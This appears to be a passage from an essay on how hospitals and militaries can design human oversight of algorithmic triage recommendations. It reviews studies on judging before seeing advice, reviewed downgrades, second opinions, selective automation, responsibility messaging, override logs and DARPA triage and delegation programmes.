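Green collected 41 laws, bills and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 insist that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against relying on any of them runs roughly as follows:

1. Human oversight protects the public only if staff can tell good algorithmic output from bad.
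2. Mostly they cannot. They follow wrong advice, and when they depart from advice they usually make the decision worse.
3. Adding a person therefore does not make a flawed algorithm safe.
4. Officials and vendors still present the person as a safeguard, so they face less pressure to fix or drop the algorithm, and the person takes the blame when it does harm.

For the second step, Green relies on research on automation bias and algorithm aversion and adds cases from policing and the courts. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden advice to release defendants, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. For the last step, he cites the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a false face match. The police chief blamed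 sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they would not trust it without frequent overrides, or if it ignores something relevant to the decision. That is too strict for triage, because no form will list everything a nurse can notice. A hospital could add a field for skin colour, but the next patient might have a dialysis catheter. A tool that omits relevant facts can still be worth using if the nurse supplies them.

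The second step is also less secure than it looks. Green acknowledges that the hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as mixed, and ask what an overseer needs in order to succeed. They name four conditions, which are easy to apply to a triage nurse:

- Causal power: she can change the result. A rule that lets her move only one level from the recommendation limits this.
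- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and what would reduce it, which is doubtful if she has thirty seconds.
- Self-control: she can stay attentive and act on her decision, even late in a long shift.
- Fitting intentions: she is trying to reduce the risk to patients, not only her own risk of blame.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. In their view, a nurse who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an error is a poor safeguard and is also hard to blame fairly. But we cannot tell from the conditions alone how often real nurses meet them.

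Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The demand for evidence is reasonable despite the objections to his argument, because even if some overseers catch errors, a hospital should find out whether its own nurses do. However, these requirements would delay the use of a good tool, and in the meantime unaided nurses would go on undertriaging patients whom it might have caught.

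### Judgment before advice

Entering a triage level before seeing the system's should protect the nurse from being drawn towards it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image. The other eight recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise their own.

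| | Advice at once | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists would be expected to agree.

Judging first made the radiologists more independent of the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Once they had answered, they rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This is a serious drawback, since the AI alone was right 94% of the time. The accuracy figures for all findings are not very informative, though, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

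Seeing the advice at once, rather than after judging first, gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong. Showing it at once is therefore better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, by the break-even calculation used earlier for explanations. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. The order seemed to matter less for findings that needed immediate care, where radiologists reported 67% of flagged findings when they saw the advice at once and 65% when they judged first. Fogliato and colleagues chose to make this last comparison only after seeing the other results.

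Judging before seeing the AI's result took no measurable extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. It also left a record of the radiologist's unaided opinion. The mock jurors' responses suggest that a radiologist who reads a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may face less blame. But a department that has its triage nurses judge first should expect them to reject more correct recommendations.

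### Free upgrades and reviewed downgrades

A department could instead restrict only overrides that make a patient less urgent. The nurse may assign any level more urgent than the system's immediately. If she wants a less urgent one, the patient keeps the system's level until a senior colleague agrees.

In the invented department of 100 patients, the nurse downgraded six patients whom the system had marked urgent. Five of those downgrades were correct, but the sixth patient was an emergency. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless upgrade, a colleague who caught that mistake would prevent as much harm as 20 needless upgrades cause. Reviewing all six downgrades is therefore worthwhile if the burden of each review is less than that of about three needless upgrades. The nurse also upgraded seven patients, two of whom were emergencies. A perfect reviewer of those seven would prevent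 only five needless upgrades, and the two emergencies might have to wait for the review.

Requiring approval does not eliminate downgrades. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the screening tool classified as mandatory, and they still declined about a third of these investigations. It is less clear whether requiring approval improves the remaining overrides, and Green lists approval requirements among the safeguards that researchers should evaluate.

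The rule suits a service where downgrades are uncommon. In the NHS 111 service, clinicians lowered 74% of the levels they reviewed, so checking every downgrade would mean triaging most of those callers a third time. In an emergency department, a nurse who has to find a busy colleague before downgrading a patient may leave the patient at level 2, which she already has reason to do if she fears blame. The urgent queue would then grow. A department that adopts the rule therefore needs to watch how many patients end up at levels 1 and 2 and make sure reviewers answer within minutes.

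### A second clinician for disagreements

The philosophical case for a second opinion applies whether the nurse rates a patient as more or less urgent than the system does. In the invented department, the nurse was right about seven of the 13 disputed patients. A colleague choosing between her level and the system's would have to be right about at least eight to improve on her, and these are likely to be difficult cases. A second opinion is most useful if the colleague knows more than the nurse or has time to examine the patient.

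Who asks for a second opinion also matters. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If a triage department had nurses judge first and made second opinions optional, the nurses who most needed one might rarely ask. The software could call the colleague automatically instead.

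The colleague should form a view of the patient before seeing either level, to avoid repeating the failure of the two-person crews in the flight simulators. To save time, the department could limit the review to disagreements that cross the line between levels 2 and 3, where a mistake does the most harm.

### Showing advice selectively and automating confident cases

A hospital could prevent some disagreements instead of reviewing them, by hiding advice that nurses use badly or by letting the system decide alone when it is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to choose between such designs without testing each one. The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI supplies a probability, $x$, that the statement is true, and its probabilities must be accurate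 on average.

1. Show people $x$ for many statements and record how often they answer correctly at each value. Call this $V(x)$.
2. Compare it with the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. If $x$ is 0.9, answering "true" is right 90% of the time.
3. Where people do worse than the AI, let the AI decide. Give them the other cases.
4. For those cases, use the shape of $V$ to decide how much to show. Hiding information amounts to replacing several probabilities with their average. If people see 50% in place of 40% and 60%, hiding helps only if they do better at 50% than they do on average at the other two.

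The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how it is worded or which other cases the AI has taken. If this assumption holds, one experiment is enough to predict the results of many designs.

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia while seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They could search the web and earned money for correct answers. They were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but on different statements. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to adopt GPT-4o's answer. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when its estimate was 50%.

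The table gives the predicted accuracy of each design, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| People see one of three signals: likely false, uncertain, likely true | 73.2% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People see the exact probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
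| AI decides confident cases, people see the probability for the rest | 75.1% |

A second experiment, with new participants, tested the five designs that involve people. Each result was within 1.6 points of the prediction. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases, showing people its probability for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the neglect of advice to people's overconfidence in their own information. Twenty-nine percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment instead gave too little weight to the AI. To correct its nurses' errors, a hospital would need to know which of these mistakes they make, but it could use the method without knowing this.

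Agarwal and colleagues also estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With it, the best design would send people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Triage differs in two ways that favour the nurse. She can see things that are not in the system's data, and a missed emergency is much worse than a needless upgrade. If a system leaves all of the 1,000 patients with a 2% risk of critical illness at level 3, it is right for 98% of them. A nurse who upgrades everyone with grey, clammy skin catches 10 of the 20 emergencies but makes 49 needless upgrades, so she is right for only 94.1%. If accuracy were the only criterion, the system should decide alone. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless upgrade, the system's decisions cause 400 units of harm and hers cause 249.

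The method can allow for this because a designer can measure harm instead of accuracy. But emergencies are rare among low-risk patients, so a hospital would need many cases to estimate how well nurses handle them.

It could still make sense to automate some decisions. If a patient's risk is 0.1%, even grey skin would raise it only to about 1%, well below the 4.8% threshold, so the nurse's observation would not change the level. The system could also move a high-risk patient to level 2 without waiting for the nurse, since the worst result is usually a needless upgrade. European law complicates both kinds of automation. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system.

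Sterz and colleagues describe another form of partial automation. The system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to stay within the set. In triage, this would prevent some bad overrides, but a nurse offered only levels 3 and 4 could not enter the more urgent level 2 for a patient who had turned grey. Nurses should therefore be allowed to choose a more urgent level than any in the set.

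Evidence for merely hiding unhelpful advice is mixed. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the probability was never predicted to do harm, but the radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain estimates. A hospital cannot assume either result will hold for its nurses. It also has to tell them what a blank recommendation means, or they may read it as approval when the system is least sure.

### Telling clinicians who is responsible

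A hospital could keep its workflow and change only what it tells clinicians about responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this online with licensed physicians in China. The analysis covers the 96 of 105 enrolled physicians who passed attention checks, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, gave a confidence rating, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

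One group read that they were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. A "dynamic" group saw reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
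| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap ranges from 0 to 1, and smaller is better. The dynamic group did significantly better than the control group on both measures. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap. Accuracy was also lower in that group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Telling physicians they bore full responsibility, which is close to what many hospitals already do, made no detectable difference. However, the groups were so small that it could have raised or lowered accuracy by nine points.

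The benefit in the dynamic group may have little to do with responsibility. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the reminders prompted physicians to verify and reconsider. A message reading only "check again" might have worked as well. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

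The dynamic group's gap of 0.040 is also surprisingly small. If it is an average over single cases, physicians must have known almost exactly which of their answers were wrong and submitted them anyway. If it compares each physician's average confidence with her score out of ten, chance alone should usually produce a larger gap. For example, a physician who had a 72% chance of being right on every case, and was 72% confident each time, would typically have a gap of about 0.11. The result needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

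The session took about ten minutes, or roughly a minute per case, which is close to the pace of triage. But a nurse would see such reminders for months, and Liu and Wu accept that she might stop noticing them. The reminders also appear only when she and the system disagree, so they could not help when both make the same mistake.

### What an override log needs

To find out whether any of these arrangements works, a hospital has to record more than the final level. Liu and Wu's experiment is a useful model because it captured the first diagnosis, the physician's confidence, her agreement with the AI, any revision and the final answer. For triage, a fair log would contain at least the following:

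- The recommendation, with the risk estimate, the threshold, the inputs and the software version. Without these, a reviewer cannot tell whether the nurse disagreed with the system's prediction or with the hospital's threshold.
- The nurse's first judgment, entered before she saw the recommendation.
- Her reason, chosen from a short list that includes "patient looks unwell" for hunches.
- The outcome, including any early treatment that may have prevented a worse one.
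- A random sample of the cases in which she agreed with the system.

Agreements matter because the person and the system agreed in two of the three missed emergencies in the invented department. At the same rates, 10,000 patients would produce 8,700 agreements, about 200 of them missed emergencies. Reviewing a random tenth of the agreements would find about 20 of these, enough to estimate the total at between 110 and 290.

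The software could also prompt nurses to give a reason in a small random share of the cases where they agree, so that deferring is not always quicker. Answering takes a few seconds, and the reasons would show whether nurses who agree have looked at the patient.

A manager should be slow to use the log to rank individuals. A nurse who was right in 7 of 13 overrides has a success rate of 54%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%. Even with hundreds of overrides, a nurse's rate may be low because she works the shifts with the hardest patients. If staff expect the log to be used against them, they will override less or record whichever reason sounds safest, and the log will become less informative.

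### When no clinician is available

After an explosion or on a battlefield, there may be no clinician to share the decision with. In that case, the system only has to do better than bystanders, or than helping whoever is closest, even if it doesn't match a good nurse.

Robots can already do part of this work in exercises. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Triage Challenge in Texas in November 2026. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) describes how the winning team's drones and robot dogs searched for casualties, assessed them and placed colour-coded pins on medics' tablets. UA.News (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that the team and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. But the team controlled its machines by hand almost 40% of the time, and DARPA's programme manager said the competitors'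 models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients.

The machines in that contest proposed an order and people acted on it. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes another casualty-assessment system intended to support responders rather than replace them.

DARPA's In the Moment programme examines whether people would hand the decision itself to an AI. The programme concerns choices on which experts disagree, so researchers cannot score an algorithm against a right answer (DARPA, 2022). Instead, they measure how a particular person weighs competing considerations, tune an AI to decide in the same way, and ask whether that person would delegate to it. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of two injured people, a thief and someone who tried to stop him. A model tuned to give weight to moral merit gives priority to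 the person who tried to stop the thief.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 US military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The researchers measured four traits, including how far each person favoured patients from their own unit. Participants trusted an AI more if its decisions resembled their own, although the correlation was weak (about 0.22). When they had to choose between an AI tuned to them and an untuned one, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time.

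Participants had to pick one of the two, so the 85% does not show that they would have delegated to either if they could have refused. British trials in October 2025 used the same methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they were judging was an AI. Those trials can show whether people will rely on a like-minded colleague, but not whether they will rely on a machine. Yet Kitware, the contractor behind some of the software, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the programme's second phase aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation.

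Preference is also a poor test of whether the decisions are right. A medic who favours his own unit will probably like an AI that does the same, but the wounded from other units have no reason to accept it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Personal priorities could at most settle cases where the injuries are equally urgent, and somebody would still have to choose whose priorities to use.

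With no nurse at the scene, the people who make that choice and decide when to deploy the system are the ones who can explain its decisions. They can limit the harm by letting the system decide only the order of treatment, and only until a medic arrives who can change that order.
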